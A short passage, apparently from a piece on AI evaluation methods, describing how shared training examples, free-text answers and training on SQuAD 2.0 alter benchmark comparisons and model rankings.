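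Liu and colleagues gave every approach the same training examples from each benchmark, a safeguard that comparisons of current models rarely have. When Chandak and colleagues replaced answer options with written answers, the ranking of the models they tested changed. Training on SQuAD 2.0 was enough to raise Llama 3 8B's score on that benchmark above Claude Opus 4.6's.
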